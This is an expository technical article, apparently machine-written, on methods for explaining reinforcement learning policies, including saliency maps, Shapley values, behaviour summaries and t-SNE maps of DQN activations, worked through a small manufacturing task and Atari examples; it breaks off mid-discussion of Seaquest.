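# Explaining reinforcement learning policies with t-SNE embeddings, state abstractions, predicates and programs

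## Reinforcement learning policies and what it means to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes an approach in which the designer specifies which outcomes count as good and leaves the agent to find behaviour that brings them about. Engineers have trained agents this way to play board games and video games, control robots and tune language models.

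Training produces a policy, which is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. In most current systems, a neural network encodes this rule as long arrays of numbers, which are hard for people to interpret. Explaining a policy means describing the rule in a way that people can follow, check, and use to predict what the agent will do in situations they have not yet observed.

### The Markov decision process

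Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A single frame of a video game usually violates this assumption because it does not show which way objects are moving, so game-playing agents often receive several frames at once.

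A deterministic policy $\pi$ is a function from states to actions:

$$\pi(s) = a$$

Some policies choose at random instead, with probabilities that depend on the state, but the deterministic kind is enough for now.

Rewards often arrive long after the action that earned them, so the next reward alone is a poor guide to what to do. Hence the value of a state, the total future reward the agent can expect from it if it follows its policy. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$,

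$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of distant rewards. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, which gives the agent a small incentive to take shorter routes. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

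The action value $Q$ is the reward the agent should expect if it takes a particular action now, perhaps one its policy would not choose, and follows the policy from then on.

$$Q_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

The two quantities are equal when the action is the one the policy chooses: $V_\pi(s) = Q_\pi(s, \pi(s))$. Given $Q$ for the best possible policy, an agent needs nothing else to act well, because it can take the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

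### An example with eight states

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduces PrereqWorld, a family of small manufacturing tasks for testing explanations. One is small enough to work through by hand.

The agent makes items one at a time and can hold at most one of each. Item 4 needs no ingredients. Item 3 needs item 4. Item 1, the goal, needs items 3 and 4. Item 2 also needs items 3 and 4, but it is useless because no recipe calls for it. Making an item uses up its ingredients. If the agent tries to make an item it already holds or lacks the ingredients for, nothing changes. The reward is 0 for the step that reaches the goal and −1 for every other step, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

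A state lists which of the four items the agent holds, so there are sixteen states. The task is over in the eight that include item 1, and the agent has a decision to make in the other eight. The code in the second column has one digit per item, in order from item 1 to item 4, and a digit is 1 if the agent holds that item.

| Items held | Code | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0000 | make 4 | −3 |
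| 4 | 0001 | make 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 0010 | make 4 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0011 | make 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0100 | make 4 | −3 |
| 2 and 4 | 0101 | make 3 | −2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0110 | make 4 | −1 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0111 | make 1 | 0 |

The values come from working backwards from the final step. With items 3 and 4 in hand, the agent makes item 1 and finishes, for a reward of 0. With only item 3, it must first make item 4, for a reward of −1. Holding only item 4 is worse than holding only item 3, because making item 3 uses up item 4 and the agent then has to make another. Starting from nothing, the best sequence is therefore 4, 3, 4, 1, with a total reward of −3.

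Action values show how bad each mistake would be. In state 0011, making item 1 has a $Q$ of 0. Trying to make item 3 or item 4 again wastes a step, so its $Q$ is −1. Making item 2 uses up both ingredients and sends the agent back to the beginning, so its $Q$ is −1 − 3 = −4. In state 0111, where the agent already holds item 2, trying to make it again does nothing and has a $Q$ of −1. So item 2 never affects the best action or the value, but it does affect the $Q$ of one bad action. Whether 0011 and 0111 count as "the same state" depends on which of these quantities one cares about.

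The sentence "make 4 if it is missing, otherwise 3 if it is missing, otherwise 1" describes the whole table. This is about as good as a policy explanation can get, because it is short, anyone can apply it, and it is right in all eight states. But it was easy to write because the state was already given as four named facts and all eight rows fit on a page.

### Why nobody can read a deep Q-network

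An agent that learns from a screen has neither convenience. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Google DeepMind published in 2015, is a neural network that estimates $Q$. It takes in the pixels and outputs one number for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of 49 Atari games, with the same network design and settings for every game, and that it scored above 75% of a professional player's level in more than half of them. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks.

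A person can see the tunnel by watching the game, but it is much harder to find in the network. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a typical Atari set-up, in which the input is a stack of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels. Each state therefore consists of 28,224 numbers, and there are too many possible states to list in a table. The network has well over a million weights, and no single weight represents the ball or the wall. Each weight slightly affects the response to many screens, and its effect depends on the other weights. The network also doesn't store the policy as a rule, since the policy exists only as the outcome of comparing the $Q$ estimates.

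Researchers can partly read a neural network policy, but doing so takes a research project for each network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They searched its internal activity for concepts that a planner would need and found plans forming there. Their most important result was that altering those plans changed the agent's behaviour, which shows that the agent uses them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which describes planning in another Sokoban network, notes that most earlier studies located concepts without recovering the algorithm that the network had learned.

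### Describing a policy afterwards, or building a readable one

One can either leave the network alone and describe it after training, or avoid the unreadable network and train a policy that people can read from the start. Researchers call these approaches "post-hoc" and "intrinsic". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds plenty of both. Among methods that yield an interpretable policy, 54 works learn it directly and 34 copy it from an opaque one.

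A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate a policy and used to explain it. To build one, Qian and colleagues run the trained agent for 1,000 episodes, record every state it visits and the action it takes there, and fit a decision tree or a simple equation to those pairs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the general method as a balance between two terms, one for how well the surrogate matches the original policy, its "teacher", and one that keeps the surrogate simple. A post-hoc description can also be a summary that chooses no actions, such as a map or a diagram. In both cases, the original network still plays the game or controls the robot.

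When a policy is readable by design, the tree or program that people read is also what selects the actions, so there can be no mismatch between the explanation and the policy. However, training must search among small, readable rules, and a good one may be hard to find or may not exist. This approach also doesn't help someone who already has a trained network and wants to understand it, because a readable policy trained separately explains only its own behavior.

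A readable form does not guarantee understanding, though. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. One of Qian and colleagues' surrogates, a tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man, first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Feature 13 is one of sixteen numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, so readers can follow the branch without knowing what it means. The same kind of model is more informative in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, because its features are physical quantities such as velocity and angle.

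### Faithfulness

Any account that stands apart from the policy can be wrong about it. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the policy does. For a surrogate $\hat\pi$ the usual measure is fidelity, the share of test states in which it picks the same action as the original:

$$F(\hat\pi, \pi) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of states in the test, and the measured fidelity depends a good deal on which states $S$ includes. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) accounts for this by defining fidelity as agreement under a specified distribution of inputs.

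The four-item task shows how much this matters. Suppose we drop the last clause of the policy, leaving the rule "make 4 if it is missing, otherwise make 3". This rule agrees with the policy in six of the eight states, a fidelity of 75%. It is wrong only when the agent holds both ingredients, but there the agent keeps trying to make a second item 3, which changes nothing, so it never finishes. A second rule copies the policy exactly while the agent lacks item 2, and otherwise keeps trying to make item 2. It agrees with the policy in only four of the eight states, a fidelity of 50%. But an agent that starts with nothing never acquires item 2, so from that start the second rule reproduces every move and earns the same −3. On the four states that the original agent visits from an empty start, the first rule's fidelity is 75% and the second's is 100%.

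Qian and colleagues found something similar in LunarLander. Their decision tree agreed with a DQN agent in 78.0% of states, and a logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features, agreed in 73.0%. The tree earned 45.6% of the agent's return (its total reward over an episode), and the logistic regression earned 198.4%. They conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity, or agreement with the agent, a secondary check. That makes sense for choosing a controller but seems backwards for an explanation, because a surrogate that earns twice the agent's return is plainly doing something the agent does not. High fidelity can also be uninformative. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout, so every surrogate matched it trivially.

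A surrogate may miss whatever made the network useful in the first place. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the data less accurately than the network did, and in some cases less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. The paper tested regression tasks rather than reinforcement learning, but the same concern applies to surrogates for policies.

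Jacovi and Goldberg require a faithful explanation to reflect the model's reasoning process, not only match its behaviour. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation that is persuasive but false. Matching actions show matching reasoning only if two models that always decide alike also reason alike. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind existing tests but do not defend it. The assumption fails even in the small example, where an eight-row lookup table and the one-sentence rule choose identical actions by different steps. A surrogate with perfect fidelity can therefore be trusted about what the agent does in the states tested, but much less about how the network chooses those actions.

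A map or diagram doesn't choose actions, so the formula does not apply to it directly. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one alternative, removing the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and seeing whether the agent's performance drops. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose something. The one-sentence rule for the four-item task loses no information about the agent's actions, but only because the policy is that simple.

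### Four kinds of explanation

A t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) map plots a network's internal states as points, so that states the network treats alike tend to lie close together. A state abstraction sorts many states into a few groups, and an abstracted policy graph adds arrows showing how the agent moves between them. Predicate-based explanations describe behaviour with yes-or-no statements that people already understand, such as "the agent holds item 4". A programmatic policy is a decision tree or short program that a person can read and a computer can run.

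## Explaining one decision and explaining a whole policy

Maps, abstractions, predicates and programs give policy-level explanations, which describe how an agent behaves across many states and over time. Much of the research on explaining agents concerns narrower, decision-level explanations of why the agent chose a particular action in a particular state.

Saulières sorts methods by what they explain: the agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a particular action in a given state. The policy group contains readable policies, summaries of behaviour, decision processes rewritten so that people can follow them, and visual analysis, which includes studies of a DQN's internal states. Other surveys divide the literature differently, and no scheme is generally accepted. Some methods also fit more than one group. A decision tree, for example, explains any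 single action through the branches that led to it, but Saulières files it under policies because the readable policy is the main product and the explanation of an action follows from it.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's input, brighter where the input has more effect on the network's output. The gradient method computes $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output $f$ changes as pixel $x_i$ changes. The gradient is fast to compute and has a clear meaning, but the changes it considers may produce images the game could never display, and people often find the maps hard to read.

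Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore used a perturbation method, which removes some information from the screen and measures how the output responds. They blur a small patch around pixel $(i,j)$ of the current frame $I_t$:

$$I'_t = I_t + m_{ij} \odot (B_t - I_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $m_{ij}$ is a soft round mask that is strongest at the chosen pixel and fades to 0 away from it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If the patch contains the ball, the network can no longer tell exactly where the ball is. The saliency of the patch is then

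$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of raw scores the network gives the actions, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame blurred at that spot. Their network also estimates the value of the state, so each frame yields a second map for the value.

Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. The maps showed that while the agent lined up this shot, its network responded to little except its own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers inferred from this that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works only because the opponent is predictable. A match against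 a different opponent would test this directly.

Another of their experiments is stronger because they knew in advance what the saliency maps should show. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded the action an expert agent would take, and trained one set of networks to imitate the expert using these hints. A control set received random values in the same pixels. The researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed the difference in all three games they tried.

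### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

Researchers usually want a saliency map to help explain an agent's behaviour, not just to show which pixels influenced it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers treated bright regions as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some were hardly testable, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

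They proposed writing each claim in a form an experiment can refute: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. To test such claims, they changed the game's state and rendered the new screen from it, whereas blurring or masking pixels produces images that no game state could have generated. They used a version of the Atari games in which an experimenter can move any object, and repeated the tests with gradient, perturbation and object-based saliency.

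The best-known claim was that an agent playing Breakout had learned to aim at tunnels, as suggested by one frame in which the gap in the bricks was highly salient. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the whole brick pattern moves sideways. Instead, moving the bricks left weakened the saliency and moving them right strengthened it. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original saliency pattern. The test refutes only the general claim, because an agent might still have learned to aim at a tunnel in one particular place.

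In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its position. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts but hardly affected the saliency of the score. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were between 0.041 and 0.274. They had also observed that enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached, but moving enemies nearer or farther away had close to zero effect on saliency.

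They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them. Their evidence comes from only two games and one training method, but it is enough to show that a plausible reading of a map can be wrong. This is compatible with the hint-pixel experiment, which tested whether the network's output depended on certain pixels. Saliency measures that dependence, whereas the claims that failed were about concepts and strategies.

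### Shapley values, counterfactual states and reward decomposition

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For an agent, the players are the features of a state. If $v(C)$ is the quantity to be explained when only the features in set $C$ are known, and $F$ is the set of all features, then feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

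The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in $v$ when feature $i$ becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. Shapley values are the only way to divide the total change among the features that meets a set of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the total.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) separate three quantities that earlier work often confused. Behaviour is the probability of an action. The outcome is the return the agent earns if it must choose its action in this state with some features hidden. The prediction is an estimate of the state's value, and a feature can inform it without affecting what the agent does. When features are hidden, they average over the states the agent visits that match the known features.

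The four-item task is small enough to compute all three by hand. An agent that starts with nothing passes once through each of the states 0000, 0001, 0010 and 0011. In 0010, it holds only item 3 and makes item 4. With every feature hidden, the probability of "make 4" is one half, because the agent does this in two of the four states. Learning that item 4 is missing raises the probability to 1, while learning only that the agent holds item 3 leaves it at one half.

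| Quantity explained in state 0010 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of "make 4" | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Outcome: return earned | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Prediction: estimated value | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |

In the outcome row, item 4 gets all the credit because an agent unaware that it is missing would waste one step on average. The prediction row differs because the value of state 0010 is −1, which is above the four-state average of −1.5. Holding item 3 raises the prediction by more than lacking item 4 lowers it. Someone who saw only the behaviour row would conclude that item 3 is irrelevant. The same researchers had already warned in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that applying Shapley values to the policy alone gives incorrect or incomplete conclusions about which features matter.

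The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly, since each extra feature doubles the number of sets $C$. Beechey and colleagues treat Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 board, with about 175,000 states, as close to the practical limit. Larger tasks need estimates. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers these and keeps the same three quantities.

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different for the agent to act differently. Given a distance $d$ between states, one looks for the nearest state with another action:

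$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s'} d(s, s') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(s') \neq \pi(s)$$

For 0010 the answer is 0011, because adding item 4 changes the action from "make 4" to "make 1". On a game screen, most small changes to the pixels would produce an impossible state. Atrey and colleagues list work by Olson and colleagues (2019) as one alternative to saliency. Olson and colleagues used a generative neural network to produce altered game states in which an Atari agent takes a different action.

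Reward decomposition explains a choice by the kinds of reward the agent expects from it. If the reward is a sum of meaningful parts, $R = \sum_c R_c$, then the action value splits in the same way:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q_\pi^{c}(s,a)$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) applied this to reinforcement learning agents. In the four-item task, one could assign each lost point to the item the agent was trying to make. In state 0011, making item 2 has a $Q$ of −4, which splits into −1 for item 2, −1 for item 3 and −2 for item 4. Making item 1 loses no points. So the agent avoids item 2 mostly because it would have to replace the ingredients. The method requires a reward that divides into parts people understand, and a game score may not divide this way.

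### The argument that single decisions are not enough

Topin and Veloso argue that no explanation of this kind can tell a supervisor whether to trust an agent. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Existing methods explain one state at a time, by identifying the features that influence the agent's decision there.
2. Those features do not reveal which actions the agent will take afterwards or what will come of them.
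3. To decide whether to trust an agent, a supervisor needs to know what it will do next and how competent it is across the states it may meet.
4. Explanations of single decisions are therefore insufficient, even when they are correct.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about later actions, and state 0010 supports it. If we add item 4, the agent makes item 1 instead. If we remove item 3, it still makes item 4. A counterfactual search or a Shapley analysis will therefore show that the agent makes item 4 because item 4 is missing, and that item 3 has no effect on this choice. This correctly explains the action, but item 3 determines what the agent does next. With item 3, the agent makes item 4 and then item 1, and is done. Without it, the first action and its explanation are the same, but the agent then makes item 3, item 4 again, and only then item 1.

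The premise about existing methods is too sweeping, though, because some explanations of single decisions do cover the future. The prediction row of the table gives item 3 the largest share, since a state's value sums up the rewards still to come. Reward decomposition goes further by breaking down the future steps by item. For "make 4" in state 0000, it shows two steps spent on item 4 and one on item 3, and in state 0010, one step on item 4 and none on item 3. These methods show the expected total and what accounts for it, but the reader has to work out the order of events. The argument is therefore sound against explanations of why the agent preferred an action, but weaker against explanations of what it expects to gain.

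### Objections

One way to explain a whole policy is to explain many single decisions and combine the results. Beechey and colleagues proved that the obvious method, averaging a feature's contribution to the probability of an action over the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them, always gives zero. This is because Shapley values measure departures from an average, which cancel out. In the four-item task, item 4 alone determines whether the agent chooses "make 4". It contributes +0.5 to that action's probability in the two states where it is missing and −0.5 in the two where the agent holds it, so its average contribution is zero.

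Some summaries are still possible despite the cancellation. One could average the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs, or average the outcome values, which Beechey and colleagues show need not cancel to zero. In the four-item task, the average outcome contributions are 1.25 for item 4, 0.75 for item 3 and 0 for item 2, which is a sensible ranking. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether such averages are useful in general. Even a good ranking of features does not give a sequence of actions, so these averages are better for describing the whole policy than for showing what the agent will do next.

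It is easier to go from an explanation of a whole policy to an explanation of one decision. Topin and Veloso group states that the agent treats alike and record which features separate the groups. For any one state, the important features are those that would move it into a different group if they changed. In tasks with fifteen items, they classified features as important or unimportant with more than 93% accuracy when they built the groups from 10% of the states the agent could face, and with 98.7% accuracy when they used 80%. "Important" has a broader meaning here than in a saliency map. Any grouping that separates states with different futures must separate 0010 from 0000, so it must count item 3 as important even though item 3 has no effect on the immediate action. Some explanations of a policy, such as decision trees, can also explain an individual action, but a set of video clips usually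 cannot.

I think the strongest objection is that some questions are about one decision. Someone investigating an accident may want to know why a vehicle turned right at a junction, and a general description of its driving would not answer that. In the hint-pixel experiment, observers could not tell the two sets of agents apart by their play, so a summary of that play would have missed the flaw that saliency maps of individual frames revealed. Greydanus and colleagues also used such maps to diagnose a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent. Its network was not responding to the ghosts, which led them to notice that the agent lost no reward when a ghost caught it. A supervisor deciding whether to deploy an agent needs an explanation of its whole policy, and an engineer looking for a fault may need explanations of single decisions as well.

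### Explaining a stretch of behaviour

Between one action and the whole policy lies a stretch of behaviour. The simplest way to learn how an agent behaves is to watch it, but most of what it does is routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed an algorithm that picks out the moments worth watching. It scores each state by how much the choice of action matters there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

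The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps the highest-scoring states it meets. It shows each one in a clip with the states before and after it, because a single state is hard to interpret without context. In experiments with Ms. Pac-Man, each summary had five clips of 40 states, and people who saw these summaries chose the better of two agents more often than people who saw random clips. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, so that five near-identical escapes from a ghost do not fill the summary.

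In the four-item task, state 0011 scores 4 and the other seven states score 1. A summary with room for one clip would show the agent arriving with both ingredients and making item 1. That moment is a good choice, but its score is high only because the agent could make item 2 instead, which it never does. Amir and Amir acknowledge that where many actions are available, the worst may be one that no agent would consider. The scores also rely on the agent's own estimates, which may miss the critical moments if the agent is poorly trained.

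Choosing clips by importance also affects what viewers believe about the agent. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, added other selection criteria, including how often the agent visits a state and how certain it is about its action. They found that clips showing only good moments, or only bad ones, gave people wrong expectations of the agent's performance. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don’t Think So*, found that separate summaries of each agent have limited use for comparing agents, and proposed summarising where the agents' policies disagree.

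HIGHLIGHTS displays sequences in order to convey a policy, and Saulières accordingly counts summaries built from such sequences as policy explanations. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, stay closer to the present moment. They start from the agent's current state, collect the states within $N$ moves of it, and sort them into groups connected by paths the agent is likely to follow. In each group $\Phi$ they then pick a few "strategic states" $g_1, \dots, g_m$, which serve as intermediate goals, by maximising

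$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} C(g_i, \Phi) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i<j} \max\bigl(\gamma(g_i, g_j),\, \gamma(g_j, g_i)\bigr)$$

$C(g_i, \Phi)$ counts the likely paths out of the group that pass through $g_i$. The second sum, weighted by $\lambda$, discourages picking states close to each other. In this sum, $\gamma$ measures how likely the agent's most probable path between two states is. In a grid world of four connected rooms, the groups roughly match the rooms and the strategic states are the doors.

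An explanation of this form suits the agent that holds only item 3. The agent makes item 4 because it is heading for state 0011, from which it can finish, and this explanation correctly reflects the role of item 3. $N$ limits how far ahead the explanation can extend. With $M$ possible actions, the number of states to examine can grow as fast as $M^N$, but it grows much more slowly in the Pac-Man game Luss and colleagues used, because many paths lead to the same states.

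## t-SNE maps of a network's internal states

A t-SNE map covers thousands of states at once, whereas explanations that look a few moves ahead cover only the surroundings of one state. An analyst looks for clusters of points and works out what the states in each cluster have in common.

The positions of points in a t-SNE map come from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. For a DQN, analysts usually take the last hidden layer, which is a list of 512 numbers. The network computes its action values as weighted sums of these numbers, so two screens with nearly the same list get nearly the same action values, even if they look different.

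### How the algorithm places the points

A flat map cannot preserve all the distances between points in 512 dimensions. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, therefore concentrated on keeping near neighbours together. Their algorithm first turns distances into probabilities. Let $x_i$ be the activations for state $i$. The probability that $i$ would pick $j$ as its neighbour falls off with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve of width $\sigma_i$:

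$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The four-item task has no network, so this example uses each state's four action values in place of activations. The values for making items 1 to 4 are (−4, −4, −4, −3) in state 0000 and (−3, −3, −2, −3) in state 0001, so the squared distance between them is 6. With $\sigma_i^2 = 3$, the neighbour probabilities for state 0000 are as follows.

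| Neighbour of 0000 | Squared distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0001 and 0101 | 6 | 0.20 each |
| 0010 and 0110 | 16 | 0.04 each |
| 0011 | 29 | 0.004 |
| 0111 | 38 | 0.001 |

The user doesn't set the widths directly, but chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have:

$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j\mid i}\log_2 p_{j\mid i}$$

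The perplexity of the table above is about 3.5. With the same width, state 0011 would have a perplexity of 4.9, because three states tie as its nearest neighbours. The algorithm adjusts $\sigma_i$ separately for each point until all points have the chosen perplexity, so it would narrow the curve around 0011 to match a perplexity of 3.5. Typical settings for real data are between 5 and 50.

Next, it averages the two directions to get one similarity per pair, where $n$ is the number of points:

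$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j\mid i} + p_{i\mid j}}{2n}$$

Each state also has a position $y_i$ on the map, and the algorithm computes similarities between these positions with a different curve, a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}\left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

The change from a Gaussian to a Student curve addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat page they can't. More generally, a page has far too little room for all the points at a moderate distance from a given point. The Student curve falls off much more slowly than the Gaussian, so that at a map distance of 3, the Gaussian term $\exp(-9)$ is about 0.0001, while the Student term is 0.1. Moderately different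 points can therefore be placed far apart on the map without much penalty, which leaves gaps between groups.

The algorithm then moves the points to make the two sets of similarities match, by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$C = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This cost is lopsided. Placing two close neighbours far apart costs a lot, because $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ small, but placing two unrelated points close together costs little. The gradient has a physical interpretation in which springs join every pair of points:

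$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}$$

A spring pulls two points together when they are too far apart on the map and pushes them apart when they are too close. Van der Maaten and Hinton start with all the points in a tiny random cloud and take 1,000 steps. For the first 50, they multiply every $p_{ij}$ by 4, so that groups form tight clumps with enough empty space around them to move past each other. The function that t-SNE minimizes has many local minima, so a new random start can give a different map. They found that quality varied little between runs, but equally good maps can arrange the same groups differently. Later theorems set out what t-SNE can misrepresent.

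### What the colours add

t-SNE uses no knowledge of the game, so the dots on its map are unlabelled. The analyst colours each dot by something recorded separately, such as the action the agent took or its estimate of the state's value. Van der Maaten and Hinton used colour to check a map of 6,000 images of handwritten digits. They made the map without using the digit labels, then coloured the dots by digit and found ten groups with almost no overlap.

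The variable used to colour the map determines what an analyst can discover. In the four-item task, states 0000 and 0100 have identical action values and should land together, as should 0001 with 0101 and 0010 with 0110. But 0111 is closer to 0010 (a squared distance of 6) than to 0011 (9), even though the agent makes item 1 in both 0111 and 0011 and both have a value of 0. These two states differ only in the action value of making item 2, which the agent never does in either. Colouring the map by action or by value would give them the same colour, so to explain the gap between them, an analyst would have to think of colouring it by the action value of making item 2.

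### Reading three Atari games

"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning", the 2015 paper on DQN, included a t-SNE map of the network's last hidden layer for the game Space Invaders, coloured by estimated value. Screens that looked alike were mostly close together, but so were some that looked different and had similar expected rewards. This suggested that the network had learned more than the screens' appearance, though the map showed little about how the agent played.

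In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) developed the idea into a method for describing a policy. They trained DQN agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and recorded 120,000 game states, each with the network's 512 activations. The original t-SNE algorithm compares every pair of points, so it becomes impractical beyond about 10,000. They therefore used a faster approximation, Barnes-Hut t-SNE. Before running it, they reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

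They did the rest of the work manually, writing code for each game to extract facts such as the ball's position or the oxygen level, and colouring the map by each in turn. Clicking on a point brought up its screen and a saliency map, and arrows on a three-dimensional version showed how the agent moved between regions. They interpreted a group of states with a clear entrance and exit as an "option", the field's term for a subroutine with its own start and stop conditions.

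In Breakout, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. The clusters differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed until the tunnel was finished, and every path out went through the same spot on the map. The estimated value rose as the tunnel deepened and peaked when it opened. After that, the agent moved to clusters in which it tried to keep the ball above the bricks.

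Unlike a saliency map, this account covers what the agent does before and after each moment. But it doesn't show that the agent has a general idea of a tunnel, because an agent that had only learned to dig on the left would produce the same clusters. Atrey and colleagues' test with shifted bricks is evidence against the agent having that general idea.

One Breakout cluster came from a bug in the emulator, the software that runs the game, which sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, like those of the other tunnel clusters. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the network represents the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. The high values support this, but the separate cluster is weaker evidence, since a ball above an unfinished tunnel also looks unusual. Colouring the map by time revealed a fault in the policy itself. With few bricks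 left, the agent kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced along a fixed path without hitting any bricks.

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and must surface for oxygen. Surfacing without a diver costs a life. The map divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether the agent had a diver on board. With a diver, the agent kept shooting until oxygen ran low, then rose towards the surface and refilled. In one region of the map, however, it went up for air too early.

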